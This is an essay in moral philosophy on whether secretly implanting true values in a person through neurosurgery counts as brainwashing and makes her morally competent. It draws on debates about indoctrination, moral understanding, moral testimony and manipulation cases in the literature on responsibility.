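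Nora's neuroscientists do well on most of these tests. In the full case, they give her true beliefs and intend her to be able to revise them, and she is in fact open-minded. Only their method counts against them. If outcome were also the test of brainwashing, the full case would not be brainwashing. A reader who feels sure that it is brainwashing has a counterexample to that test.

### Evidence instead of truth

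Michael Hand's view combines method with outcome. Tillson, in *Autonomy, Rationality and Religious Initiation*, reports that Hand understands indoctrination as persuasion by non-rational means, and thinks it harms people by giving them beliefs that resist revision and correction. Hand used the idea against schools that teach religious belief. He argued that nobody knows any religious claim to be true, so no teacher can prove one to her pupils, and if they come to believe it, she must have persuaded them in some other way. On this view, what we know matters because it determines which methods a teacher can use. If there are good arguments against callousness, someone could have tried them on Nora, and the neuroscientists have less excuse for operating. In the full case, though, the neuroscientists used non-rational means without causing the harm Hand describes, because they did not leave Nora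 with beliefs that resist correction.

According to Tillson, teachers do wrong when they teach as true what is not known to be true. His book *Children, Religion and the Ethics of Influence* (2019) largely avoids the dispute over the word "indoctrination", in which David Copp had defended moral education in *Moral Education versus Indoctrination* (2016). Wareham (2024), in *Noncognitive religious influence and initiation in Tillson’s Children, Religion and the Ethics*, sets out Tillson's rule that teachers should promote a belief or attitude if it would be irrational to lack it, discourage it if it would be irrational to have it, and otherwise discuss it without taking sides. A teacher who presents an open question as settled makes it harder for her pupils to find the truth.

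This is close to the idea that true values make the difference, but Tillson's standard is evidence, and evidence doesn't always support what is true. Suppose it is wrong to eat oysters, but the arguments on each side are about equally good. A teacher who tells her class that it is wrong has taught them something true but has still broken Tillson's rule. Another teacher, whose evidence is excellent but misleading, may follow the rule and still teach something false.

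Tillson also says that we wrong children if we give them attitudes very different from the ones they have most reason to have. It does not follow that giving someone the right attitudes never wrongs her, and he holds that nobody may force adults to accept things that are good for them. He does think that society may impose education on adults for the sake of *other people*. This exception might cover Nora, since her neighbour would certainly benefit, but compulsory classes would leave her free to disagree with the teacher.

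Wareham thinks that the rule permits too much. She imagines a Catholic school that teaches its Church's view of homosexuality, tells pupils that other people disagree and lets them make up their own minds, but also brings them up to feel that they could never belong to any other community. They may develop an aversion to homosexuality because they fear losing their place, and since the community might ostracise them, the feeling is not irrational. In her view the school has left their reason intact but restricted their autonomy, their ability to decide for themselves what makes a life valuable. Tillson answers that the pupils have no strong reason to reject people just to fit in, so his rule already forbids what the school does. That answer would not work for Nora in the full case, because her new values are the ones she has most reason to hold. If there is something wrong with the way she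 got them, Wareham's appeal to autonomy explains it better than Tillson's rule does.

Matthew Clayton objects that it is unjust for the state to make citizens pay for schools that promote ethical or religious claims they reject, even if the claims are correct. Tillson replies that children's interest in reliable information outweighs adults' interest in feeling at home in their society. David Lewin doubts that anyone can be certain of such claims. He would let teachers guide children towards a way of life if the teachers sincerely believe it will benefit the children and admit that their perspective comes from a particular time and culture. Nora's neuroscientists sincerely believe they are benefiting her, but they can hardly make that admission to her while she is asleep. Tillson replies to Lewin that the evidence supports some hypotheses better than others, whatever a community believes.

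Anca Gheaus would let children take part in several conflicting faiths, so that the influences balance. Tillson sees some merit in this for religion, but he would not have children spend as much time with the Ku Klux Klan as with anti-racist campaigners. That seems right. Teaching that favours one side need not be brainwashing if the reasons also favour that side.

### Four students

Suppose that we have duties to poor people in distant countries, and that four students arrive at university with no opinion on the matter. Ines's lecturer argues that we have such duties, answers her objections and convinces her. Someone puts a drug in Marek's coffee that gives him the same belief. Joan's lecturer argues honestly and carefully that we owe distant people nothing, and convinces her. Someone puts a different drug in Pavel's coffee, which gives him Joan's belief.

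Marek was brainwashed and Ines was not, but truth cannot explain the difference because both believe something true. Pavel and Joan differ in the same way, though both believe something false. Joan's lecturer was wrong, but she heard his reasons and could have rejected them. In both pairs, the method used to instill the belief explains why one person was brainwashed and the other was not.

Truth does explain why Ines's lecturer did better by her than Joan's did, and why we may hesitate to say that Joan's lecturer *educated* her on this subject. Education aims at knowledge, as Wareham points out, and nobody can know what is false. If so, successful education requires both truth and a suitable method, whereas brainwashing depends on the method and the lack of agreement. The reply treats a condition that may be necessary for education as if it were sufficient.

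A defender might answer that this overlooks the word "reliably". Perhaps the chemists who made Marek's drug have never been wrong about ethics, while lecturers are often wrong. A student who cared only about having true beliefs would then do better with the drug. But the reliability is the chemists', not Marek's, and if they had made a mistake, he would have believed that too. A patient who takes her doctor's word also relies on someone else's knowledge, but she has reasons to trust the doctor and can ask for a second opinion. Wareham adds that a closed-minded person goes on believing something after it has stopped being true. If the drug has permanently convinced Marek that he owes money to the people of one country, he will keep sending it even after they become richer than he is.

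Whether teaching is brainwashing depends on whether the student has a chance to assess the view before she holds it, not on whether the teacher uses arguments or drugs. A drug that calms a student's nerves so that she can follow the lecture helps her to judge for herself, much like the glasses on Dennett's list. A lecturer who presents only feeble objections to his own view can get around his students' judgement without anyone noticing, himself included. In the full case, Nora can assess her values only once she has them. If the neuroscientists had given her just the ability, and she had then worked out that she ought to have helped her neighbour, she would have reached the values herself, though the neuroscientists would still have operated on her without asking.

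Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and indoctrination*, argues that we can learn something about teaching even from a case as exotic as secret surgery. He thinks that a form of freedom he calls social autonomy is essential to understanding what is wrong with ordinary indoctrination, and that it also explains what is wrong in more fanciful cases of manipulation.

### The taught case

Few people would call the taught case brainwashing, although Nora never asked for her acquaintance's arguments. If she tires of them, she can change the subject or stop answering the phone. The arguments fit Israel Scheffler's description of teaching, quoted by Wareham, as an attempt to bring about belief through "the exercise of free rational judgment by the student".

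The acquaintance's example fits it less well. If she helps the neighbour up while Nora watches, Nora may notice how little effort it takes and how much it matters to him, and these are reasons to help. But Nora may simply admire her and want to be like her. The psychologist Herbert Kelman called this kind of influence identification, and it would have worked equally well if the acquaintance had been a thief whom Nora admired.

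The arguments may not appeal purely to reason either. Merry, in *Indoctrination, Moral Instruction, and Nonrational Beliefs*, observes that much moral teaching relies on sentiment, as when we ask a child how she would like it if someone treated *her* that way. This is often hard to tell apart from guilt or social pressure. But even if the question makes her feel guilty, she can still see from it that other people's pain is like her own. A method test that ruled out every appeal to feeling would condemn most of what parents and friends do to improve one another. A better test is whether the feeling replaces the person's judgement or draws her attention to something she can then judge.

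The taught case also raises a difficulty about what Nora was like beforehand. If argument could change her, she seems to have been competent all along, like Wolf's professor Rose. If argument could not change her, the taught case could not happen to her, and the neuroscientists had no better method to use. But the acquaintance takes her time, which allows a third possibility. At first the acquaintance may reach Nora only through liking and imitation, much as children begin, and Nora may gradually become able to weigh moral arguments as a result.

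### Training before reason

When a two-year-old bites her brother, her parents say a firm "no" and perhaps sit her on the stairs for a few minutes. She has not agreed to this training, and they cannot wait until she is able to weigh reasons. A test that identifies brainwashing by its method therefore seems to classify all decent parents as brainwashers, which makes it useless for distinguishing brainwashing from education.

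Philosophers of education know a version of this problem as the paradox of indoctrination. Children cannot think rationally until someone has instilled the habits and beliefs that rational thinking depends on, and no one can do that by giving them reasons. Lopez (2012), in a doctoral dissertation, accepts that institutional education is therefore indoctrinative in its very conception. Wareham disagrees. She thinks that instilling beliefs that help a child to reason is not indoctrination, because indoctrination closes a person's mind.

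For small children, a method test has to take account of the outcome. One could argue that parents don't bypass a small child's judgement, because she doesn't have any yet. But the same would be true of a cult that raised babies to hate outsiders. To tell the cult from the parents, we have to ask how the training affects the judgement the child will have later, and in particular whether she will be able to question what she learned.

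Merry judges moral instruction similarly. He thinks even heavy instruction, including religious instruction, can give children commitments on which their reason and autonomy later depend, provided it leads to some reflection. He believes that killing is horrible, but he hopes his own children will be able to consider whether euthanasia might be justified. He admits that some people never escape the fear instilled in them in early childhood. Clayton would also ask whether the children, once grown, would consent to their upbringing.

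Hand is less worried about parents than about schools. Young children naturally defer to their parents, and this can be a perfectly rational way to form beliefs because their parents know so much more than they do. Tillson replies that children who trust their parents may still end up with an outlook that is very hard to revise. People interpret new evidence in light of what they already believe, and a family's religion may supply beliefs about the self, the world and the meaning of life all at once.

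A defender of truth-based accounts could argue that if we excuse parents because their training produces an adult who can think for herself, perhaps we should also excuse Nora's neuroscientists, who produce one overnight. The comparison is fair as far as the result goes, but a toddler has no judgement for her parents to consult, whereas Nora was an adult. Even if she was as blind to moral reasons as JoJo, she could have told the neuroscientists whether she wanted anyone to operate on her brain. They operated in secret, so she had no chance to refuse.

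## Whether someone given true values can tell right from wrong

A defender of truth-based accounts can agree that the neuroscientists brainwashed Nora and that all her new values are true, but deny that the brainwashing made her competent, because in the bare case she cannot tell right from wrong. This reply suits any account that treats competence as an ability, as Wolf's sanity condition does. Its strength depends on what the ability involves. Some philosophers think that a competent person must be able to explain her moral judgements, while others think that she could take many of them from somebody else.

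### A letter for the neighbour

Suppose that the neighbour is in hospital after another fall and Nora is collecting his post. A letter marked "urgent" arrives from his landlord. The neuroscientists gave her the true beliefs that it is wrong to open other people's letters and that she ought to help a neighbour who cannot manage by himself, but no belief about what to do when the two conflict. If she understood that opening someone's letters is usually wrong because it is up to him who knows his business, she would first ring the ward and ask him. If he were too ill to speak, she would try his daughter, or consider whether he would rather lose some privacy than lose his flat. In the bare case, none of this occurs to her. She wants to do the right thing as much as anyone, but without help she can only guess.

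The neuroscientists could add a belief about urgent letters, but Nora would soon meet another case they had not thought of. They could instead give her a general principle that implies the answer to every moral question, if such a principle exists. To apply it, she would have to notice which facts about the letter matter, and that is most of what she cannot do.

Nora's beliefs are true, but it is less clear whether she *knows* that leaving the man on the stairs would be wrong. Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, borrows Plato's image of knowledge as true judgement that has been tied down, so that the person is not just right by luck. The neuroscientists took care to choose truths, but as with Marek's drug, Nora herself is not the source of the reliability. But Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, points out that we usually accept that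 people can learn from a source without checking it first. A tourist who asks a stranger the way can come to know where the station is. By this standard Nora may know a good deal about right and wrong, although the tourist remembers asking someone, while Nora has no idea where her beliefs came from. Even if she has this knowledge, it does not help her with the letter.

### Explaining why, and knowing enough

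According to Hills, Nora lacks *moral understanding*, a grasp of why something is right or wrong. Hills analyses this grasp as six abilities. Someone who understands why it would be wrong to leave the neighbour on the stairs can follow another person's explanation that he is hurt and cannot get up, and can give that explanation in her own words. If she learns that he is hurt, she can conclude that it would be wrong to leave him, and if she learns only that it would be wrong, she can work out the reason. She can also draw both inferences in similar cases, such as when a cyclist is lying in the road.

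In the bare case, Nora can do hardly any of this. She could memorise the words "because he is hurt", but if the neighbour asked whether she would have had to help him if he had only sat down for a rest, she would not know how to answer.

Hills holds that knowledge and understanding can each occur without the other. Suppose a seriously ill friend asks you to help her die, and you do what your priest advises. If you rightly trust him, you know what to do, but you do not understand why it is right. Or suppose you read in a textbook that Pol Pot was responsible for millions of deaths, and you conclude that he was evil. If the textbook is wrong about almost everything else, it is too unreliable for you to know that he was evil, but Hills thinks you can still understand why he was.

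Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, rejects this separation and defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong. She compares the reader of such a textbook to a woman looking at a box that looks like an apple and happens to have one inside. The woman correctly believes that there is an apple in front of her, and she has used her eyes in the normal way, but she does not see the apple. Sliwa thinks the reader has likewise used her capacity for moral understanding without understanding why the dictator was evil. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, also argues that to understand why an action is wrong is simply to know why.

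On Sliwa's account, a person understands why something is wrong if she knows *enough* about why it is wrong, and how much is enough depends on the context. Other people can therefore sometimes give us understanding by telling us things. In one of her examples, Samir has a bad feeling about his best friend's new boyfriend and is unsure whether to say so. He sees that honesty and his friend's well-being are reasons to speak and that the risk to the friendship is a reason to keep quiet, but he does not know how to weigh them. When someone whose judgement he trusts tells him that the reasons for honesty are stronger, Samir understands why he should speak, although he did not reach the conclusion himself.

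Samir had already noticed everything that mattered before his adviser supplied the last piece. Nora, in the bare case, would have noticed none of it, so Samir's case doesn't show that surgery can produce understanding as advice can. Sliwa also distinguishes understanding a particular matter from having the general capacity to understand such matters. That capacity requires a mechanism in the person's mind that leads to understanding when she uses it correctly. A newborn baby does not have this capacity yet. A stock of true beliefs is not such a mechanism, so Nora is incompetent on Sliwa's view as well as on Hills's.

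The two views differ over how we can tell. Sliwa does not require a competent person to be able to explain herself. Before "stalking" became a common term in the early 1990s, a victim might have known very well how someone was wronging her without being able to convey it to anyone. Howell describes Ursula, who is bad at giving reasons and not much better at following them, but reliably does the right thing, feels the right way about it and gives good advice. It would be strange to say that Ursula cannot tell right from wrong. So Nora may be competent even though she cannot tell her neighbour why she helped him. Nora's trouble with the letter is better evidence, because Ursula would know what to do with it.

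The reply may hold only for a while. Children begin by taking moral claims on trust, and Howell thinks their weak early knowledge becomes stronger as they learn the reasons. Nora wakes up with many true moral beliefs, an adult's intelligence and a desire to do right. If she starts to wonder what the acts she believes are wrong have in common, she may be able to deal with such a letter by the spring. She would then have become competent partly by her own efforts, but the brainwashing would have made this possible, and the objector may still object to that.

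### Values taken over ready-made

Howell imagines a phone app that answers any moral question correctly. Its users know that it is reliable, so they lack neither truth nor knowledge. Yet something seems wrong with a person who has to look up whether suffering is bad, though nobody minds if a visitor to New York relies on her phone to find a restaurant. Howell's explanation is that moral beliefs acquired this way remain largely isolated from the rest of a person's character. Someone who believes on good authority that *Aida* is a great opera may still find it boring, and someone who learns from the app that suffering is bad may still feel nothing when he sees it. He will also have difficulty fitting the belief with his others or applying it to a new case.

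Gary, one of Howell's characters, distrusts his own moral intuitions and looks everything up in an app. Howell allows him one virtue, which is that he wants the right moral beliefs and is good at getting them. Nora cannot take even that credit, because she was asleep when she acquired hers. She does have one advantage over Gary, since the neuroscientists gave her motives as well as beliefs, which an app is unlikely to do. But she may still lack the right feelings. She may help the neighbour up every time and resent it, much as someone might give money away and suffer selfish pangs. Howell would say that such a person is not generous. He is probably right, but a resentful helper can still see that she ought to help, so Nora's lack of feeling counts against her virtue more than against her competence. Her beliefs are so isolated that she cannot use them to work anything out, and this does count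 against her competence.

Other philosophers think there is nothing wrong with relying on someone else in moral matters. Sliwa (2012, *In defense of moral testimony*) points out that people ask for moral advice all the time. For example, Tom and Sara are planning their wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his parents, who are richer than hers, to pay more. They worry that their interests may affect their judgement, so they ask a friend. Also, just as some doctors are better than others at reading X-rays, some people are better at noticing that a remark is unfair or an email is rude, and it makes sense to consult them.

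Sliwa agrees that some cases are disturbing. For example, a man sees a child drowning, but he is wearing an expensive new suit, so he phones a friend to ask whether he should save her. Sliwa thinks cases like this disturb us because of something other than the person's reliance on testimony, such as his moral ignorance. The same goes for Nora, who needed someone else to give her the belief that she should not leave an injured man on the stairs.

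Even if Sliwa is right about moral advice, it doesn't follow that Nora is competent. Tom and Sara noticed that their plan raised a question of fairness, suspected themselves of bias and chose a sensible adviser, which takes some competence. Nora did none of this. The debate about moral testimony is also unsettled. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, thinks that a moderate suspicion of moral testimony is justified, but that all the major explanations for it fail, including those that appeal to understanding and to virtue. The conclusion about Nora doesn't depend on how this debate is resolved, because even if it is fine to take over other people's moral beliefs, a person who can do nothing else will still not know what to do with the letter.

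### If Nora finds out

In 2006 the philosopher Richard Joyce imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo (quoted in Sinclair, *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*). If you had always believed that Napoleon lost, and then discovered that someone once slipped you the pill, the discovery would not show that he won, but Joyce thinks it would be enough to put your belief "on the dubious list". He meant this as a parallel to evolution. If we have moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors cooperate, and would have them whether or not they were true, he thinks we have no grounds for keeping them.

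Suppose Nora finds out about the operation. Unlike in Joyce's case, the neuroscientists chose her beliefs *because* they were true, but she does not know that. Even if she finds their notes, which list the beliefs and call them all true, she still has to decide whether to trust the team's moral judgement. One belief on the list is presumably that nobody should operate on a person's brain in secret. If she relies on it, she will think badly of the team, and may then begin to doubt the rest of the list. The list could still be true, since people who behave badly can know very well what is right, but she would be unwise to take their word for it.

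You could check a belief about Napoleon in a library. In the bare case, the closest Nora can come to this is asking other people. She can find out whether people who have not had the operation also think it wrong to leave an injured man on the stairs, and their agreement is some evidence that the neuroscientists did not make it up. Howell discusses the difficulty that we seem to need some of the answers already to check whether somebody is a good judge of moral questions. He replies that we can often rely on what others say about a person's reliability, as we do with scientists. That helps Nora only if she has decent neighbours, since the same inquiry at the court of JoJo's father would have confirmed quite different beliefs.

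In the full case she can also examine the reasons for herself, but her ability to do so came from the same operation. Joyce considers a similar case, in which a pill makes people form all sorts of beliefs about Napoleon, and things in their surroundings trigger particular ones at random. He thinks these beliefs would be just as dubious. But nothing triggers Nora's judgements at random. She judges that it would be wrong to leave the man because he is in pain, and she would not judge it wrong if he were only resting.

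Sinclair makes the same kind of point against the argument from evolution. Suppose I judge that Jones is wrong to torture someone, partly because evolution gave me a capacity for moral judgement and partly because the torture causes agony. If the agony makes the act wrong, my judgement depends on what makes it true. Had the act not been wrong, it would not have caused agony, and I would not have condemned it. Sinclair admits that this reasoning is somewhat unsettling, because it assumes that causing agony is wrong. But he thinks it is legitimate, because the burden of proof is on whoever claims that our judgements would be the same whatever the moral truth was.

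Nora could use this argument against someone who claims to have *proved* that her values are worthless. It helps her much less when she is wondering whether to keep them, because the neuroscientists also gave her the belief that the neighbour's pain matters. Suppose a different team had used the same technique to teach another patient that weakness deserves contempt. She despises the man on the stairs because he is weak, and would not if he were strong, so by her own standards her judgements are just as sensitive to the truth. Hills says that a person may think she has moral understanding when she does not, and this patient would not suspect that she was the one who lacked it.

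Nora cannot vindicate all her values without relying on any of them. But neither can anyone else, since, as Wolf pointed out, the self that examines a person's values is a product of her upbringing. If this makes Nora incompetent, it makes everyone incompetent. Her position is still worse than other people's, because she has specific evidence that strangers chose her values, and she could reasonably be less confident and check more. In the full case she can check one value while relying on other values for the moment, but in the bare case she can only count how many people agree with her.

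If Nora loses some of her confidence, she does not necessarily lose her competence. A wine taster who learns that her diploma is a forgery may doubt herself, but she can taste as well as she did the day before. On Sliwa's view, however, understanding requires knowledge, so if Nora's doubts are serious enough to deprive her of moral knowledge, they also deprive her of understanding, at least until she has dealt with them. A follower of Hills could say that she still understands why it is wrong to leave the man, even if she no longer knows that it is.

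### Credit for doing right

A further test is whether Nora deserves any credit for helping, since many philosophers think that people deserve praise only when they do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, defends this view with Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a good reputation is profitable. Even if the pursuit of profit always led to fair prices, the grocer would still act well only by accident, because he has no interest in what makes his prices fair. Clancy (2017), in *What Counts as Desiring the Actual Good?*, reports that Julia Markovits has proposed a similar account, on which people deserve praise when they respond to what is actually good.

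Nora is not like the grocer, because she wants to do what is right. Arpaly argues that wanting this is not always enough to deserve praise. She imagines an extremist, Ron, who would very much like to kill a woman called Tamara. He believes that it is wrong to kill a fellow Jew but not wrong to kill in general. Because Tamara is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing, he leaves her alone. He is right that he should not kill her, but he deserves no praise, since her being Jewish is not what makes killing her wrong. Unlike Ron, Nora has no false idea of why she should act as she does. But in the bare case she has no true idea of why she should help her neighbour either, and his pain does not move her, just as Tamara's humanity does not move Ron.

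Huckleberry Finn is almost her opposite. Arpaly suggests that while spending time with Jim, Huck comes to see him as a person like himself, and that this stops him from turning Jim in, even though he still believes he should. On this reading, Huck responds to the right reasons despite having the wrong beliefs, and Arpaly praises him.

Some philosophers might give Nora credit. According to Sliwa (2016), an action has moral worth if a concern to do what is right and the knowledge that it is right together motivate it. Howell also doubts that people who take their moral beliefs from others must act for the wrong reasons. He considers two children who learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong, and Howell finds no fault with her reason. If Sliwa and Howell are right and Nora has moral knowledge,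 she deserves praise for helping even in the bare case. Hills would disagree. In her view, someone who relies on a priest's word when a dying friend asks for help may do the right thing, but the action is not fully worthy.

This dispute matters less to the defender than it seems. If the more generous view is correct, a person can deserve praise just for acting on a true belief that somebody else supplied, so the fact that she deserves praise does not show that she could have found the answer herself. For example, Nora might deserve credit for helping the neighbour up even if she has no idea what to do about his post.

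### Adding the understanding

The objector now changes the case, first by supposing that the neuroscientists give Nora the reason for each of her moral beliefs as well as the belief itself. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, hold that people can learn moral reasons from what others tell them, and perhaps Nora could learn them in her sleep. Knowing the reasons would still not be enough for her to tell right from wrong. The philosopher Stephen Grimm, whom Sliwa quotes, notes that you can accept every step of a mathematical proof on someone's word without seeing how the theorem follows. Nora could likewise know that the neighbour's letters are private because his business is his own, and fail to see that this is a reason to ring him up.

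In the full case, therefore, the neuroscientists give Nora the grasp itself. They do not have to put anything into words, and if she lacks the concept of privacy, they can give her that too. This differs from testimony, since Sliwa argues that what people can learn from testimony depends on the words available and on what they already know. When a doctor tells two people that their friend died of small cell carcinoma, for example, the one with medical training learns more.

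She now passes every test that she failed before. When the letter arrives, she rings the ward. She has all six abilities that Hills lists and the capacity that Sliwa describes. She helps the neighbour on the stairs because he is hurt, so her reasons would also satisfy Arpaly.

The defender could also use Howell's work to require that Nora have moral intuitions and feelings. Howell's character Urkel knows moral theory thoroughly and can explain and justify any verdict, but he never looks at a case and feels that something is not right. He has to ask the app whether causing needless pain is bad, and once it answers he can do the rest himself. Howell thinks that Urkel has understanding but is still seriously deficient. If the neuroscientists gave Nora only a gift for explanation, she might be like him, and we could reasonably doubt that she can tell right from wrong. But the objector can add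 the missing intuitions and feelings to the case, along with any other feature of Nora's present mind that the defender requires.

The defender might say instead that nobody can install such an ability, since Sliwa's comparison with X-rays suggests that moral judgement takes practice, and nothing else may be able to replace practice. But practice presumably makes a doctor better by changing her brain, and if someone could make the same changes directly, it is hard to see why she would read X-rays any worse. Neither Hills's list of abilities nor Sliwa's definition includes a requirement about how the person acquired them.

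Hills does provide a smaller objection. She distinguishes having moral understanding from *exercising* it, which means reaching a judgement by using the abilities oneself. When Nora wakes up, she has the abilities but has not yet used them. She believes it is wrong to leave the man on the stairs because the neuroscientists gave her that belief, even though she could now work it out herself. She could not scrutinise her reasons while she slept, but they can pass her scrutiny at breakfast if she reopens the question and thinks it through. Her judgement about the letter will be her own from the start. Nora therefore does differ from other people, though perhaps for less than a day, in that she has not yet used the competence she has.

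The reply therefore succeeds against the bare case, and it gives defenders a good reason to say that competence takes more than true values. But it has very little force against the full case. Suppose another woman reached Nora's understanding over forty years of ordinary life, and both would now make the same judgements for the same reasons. A defender who calls only the other woman competent has to appeal to Nora's past, because he can no longer point to anything that one of them can see or do and the other cannot.

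## Whether it matters how a person came by good values

Philosophers have long argued about whether a person's past can make the kind of difference that would separate Nora from the woman with forty years' experience. The debate is usually about responsibility for particular actions, not competence. On the *historical view*, a person's responsibility for an action depends partly on how she acquired the attitudes behind it. On the *structural view*, it depends only on her psychology when she acts.

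### Beth, Sally and Chuck

Alfred Mele devised many of the cases in this dispute. Cyr, in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, retells his 2006 version of Beth's story, in which she is a philosopher rather than a student. Her dean wants her to be more like her colleague Ann, who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is equally talented, but after years of careful thought she values many things above philosophy. Without telling either woman, the dean hires psychologists, who discover that Ann's productivity comes from her peculiar hierarchy of values, and brainwashers, who instil the same hierarchy in Beth and destroy every value that competes with it. Beth then stays at the office into the evening to review a journal manuscript. Ann would be responsible for doing that, but Beth seems not to be, even though their values are now alike.

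*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, a survey by De Marco and Cyr, presents a more violent pair of characters from Mele's 2019 book. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he tortured animals with some misgivings, so he set out to get rid of the misgivings, and succeeded. Sally is one of the gentlest people on Earth. One night, psychologists erase her competing values and give her Chuck's, but leave her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour she has never liked. The desire surprises her, but it fits her new values perfectly, and she kills him that afternoon. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his murders and that Sally is not responsible for hers.

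In "One Good Day" Mele reverses the story. The manipulators erase Chuck's values and give him values like Sally's, and he does charitable deeds that would have been unthinkable for him before. This is the closest of Mele's cases to Nora's. A milder one comes from an interview with Mele published by the Social Trends Institute. Manny cares little about his daughter's welfare until alien scientists replace his values overnight with those of George, a good father. The two men then make the same decision, but Mele holds that only George deserves credit for it.

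### Mele's condition

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, restates the historical condition that he defends with such cases. A person does not act freely, and is not responsible for what he does, if all of the following are true:

- For years, until the manipulators got hold of him, his values ruled out his acquiring even a desire to do that kind of thing.
- He was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
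- Very recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed his values and so made the action attractive to him.
- Because of the change, either he cannot bring himself to do anything else, or he can do so only by drawing on values that the manipulators have just given him and that are radically unlike the ones they erased.

Chuck meets this description on his good day, so on Mele's view he earns no credit for his charity.

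Mele's condition does not mention bypassing, but De Marco and Cyr count him among the philosophers who use it to explain these cases. On such views, De Marco writes in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, the victim acts on attitudes she acquired in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life. The last clause of Mele's condition shows how thorough the bypassing has to be. Nothing Sally had built up over the years influenced the change, and none of it remains to restrain her afterwards.

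Other philosophers think the manipulator's presence makes the difference, which can be tested with a case that has no manipulator. Natalie is as sweet as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm over her house changes her in the same way, and she too kills her neighbour. De Marco and Cyr point out that anyone who excuses Natalie can't be reacting to a manipulator. Xiaofei Liu has argued that such cases count against bypassing views, which De Marco denies. For the objector, Natalie's storm raises the same problem as the lightning that might have rearranged Nora's brain.

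Mele's condition clearly applies to Nora only if she resembled Chuck and had made herself so callous that helping her neighbour was out of the question. If she was competent all along, like Wolf's professor Rose, her old values did not rule out a desire to help. If she was as blind as JoJo, she was probably not responsible for having those values.

Mele would probably reach the same verdict about the other Noras, judging by what he says about a little boy, Mike. Mike is a rascal who would have been unkind to his playmate today, but while he slept, manipulators replaced his values with those of a very nice boy, Mickey. Mike is too young to have long-standing values for which he is responsible, so the condition does not cover him. Mele is still strongly disinclined to hold him responsible for his kindness. Manipulators implanted the values behind it without his consent, those values are very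 different from the ones they erased, and he had no chance of being kind without the manipulation. These three points also apply to Nora in the full case, at least if she would otherwise have stepped over the neighbour again.

### People without a past

Mele requires only that a responsible person lack a certain kind of past, so she need not have a past at all. His example is Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs, desires and values and the ability to shed any of them. Mele does not claim that such a being is possible, but he thinks that if she is, she could be responsible for the first thing she does.

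Fischer and Ravizza (1998) require more: a responsible person must have made the mental mechanism behind her action her own by "taking responsibility" for it. She must see that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly resent or thank her for them, and she must base this view of herself on evidence in an appropriate way. If that means learning from the consequences of her own past actions, Athena does not meet this requirement.

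Mele's counterexample is Phil, a kind man who has concluded from philosophical arguments that nobody is ever a fair target for resentment or gratitude. Surgeons secretly change his mind about this overnight, without drawing on anything in his experience. The next morning he helps to build a house for a charity, as he often does at weekends, and for once thinks he deserves some credit. Mele expects that most readers would be hard to persuade that Phil is not responsible for his good deed. That seems right, and it suggests that people are troubled by the scale of the change in Sally and Chuck, not by the surgery. But Phil, unlike Nora, was already kind, so her case is less like his than a defender might want.

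### If only the present counts

Harry Frankfurt denies that any of this matters. If a person wholeheartedly stands behind the desire he acts on, and his attitudes are well integrated with one another, then for his responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted by Mele). On this view, Sally is responsible for the murder, Chuck for his charity, and Nora, in the full case, for helping her neighbour.

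Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, agrees with Frankfurt but thinks his account is harder to defend than it needs to be. Frankfurt asks whether a person endorses her desires, so a critic can ask where the endorsement came from and why it should represent her own view. Talbert asks instead what she takes to be a reason. If you know that satisfying a desire will injure me and still think you have good reason to satisfy it, I can learn something true about your attitude to me without knowing how you came to weigh reasons that way. Talbert follows P. F. Strawson's tradition, in which blame is a response to this kind of ill will. In an early version of Mele's story, the manipulators turn Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert thinks that if she then maliciously hurts someone, her victim may reasonably blame her.

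Talbert is writing about blame, but his argument seems to work equally well for gratitude. When Nora helps her neighbour up because he is in pain, he can see that she cares more about his pain than about the minute it takes to help him, and nothing he might learn about her brain would show that he was mistaken. A defender of the historical view can answer that the good will is real but is not Nora's own. That defender still concedes that whoever helped the neighbour noticed what mattered about his situation and acted on it.

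A case of David Brink's, which Cyr quotes, shows the same thing more clearly because the manipulation in it creates an ability. Fig has a psychosis and believes that Professor Plum is a threat to her, but she is too incompetent to act on the belief. Manipulation that bypasses her agency makes her able to respond to reasons, and she then kills Plum. Brink holds her fully responsible, exactly as if she had always had the ability. Cyr finds it highly counterintuitive that she is *fully* responsible. They disagree about how much her history should reduce her blame, but neither uses that history to deny that she can now respond to reasons.

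### Partial credit

Cyr takes a position between Frankfurt's and Mele's, which he calls history-sensitive structuralism. On this view, a person's past can reduce her responsibility but cannot by itself remove it. His argument starts from constitutive luck, which is luck in being the kind of person you are. Every child begins with a character that is entirely a matter of luck, so if anyone is ever responsible for anything, some people must be responsible despite having such characters. Cyr finds no relevant difference between such a child and Beth just after the brainwashing. He concludes that Beth is responsible too, but less than Ann, because the more an action depends on luck, the less control we have over it. As Beth reflects on her new values and reshapes or endorses them, her responsibility grows as a child's does.

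Mele replies that there is a relevant difference, because a normal child has had some control over his values and a child whose values manipulators have just replaced has had none. Before a normal child does anything for which he is responsible, he has already learned from the consequences of his actions and changed his behaviour a little. Michael McKenna answers that the values either child starts with are just dumb luck. Cyr agrees with McKenna, since neither child was responsible for shaping his values, but he acknowledges that philosophers on Mele's side will have different intuitions.

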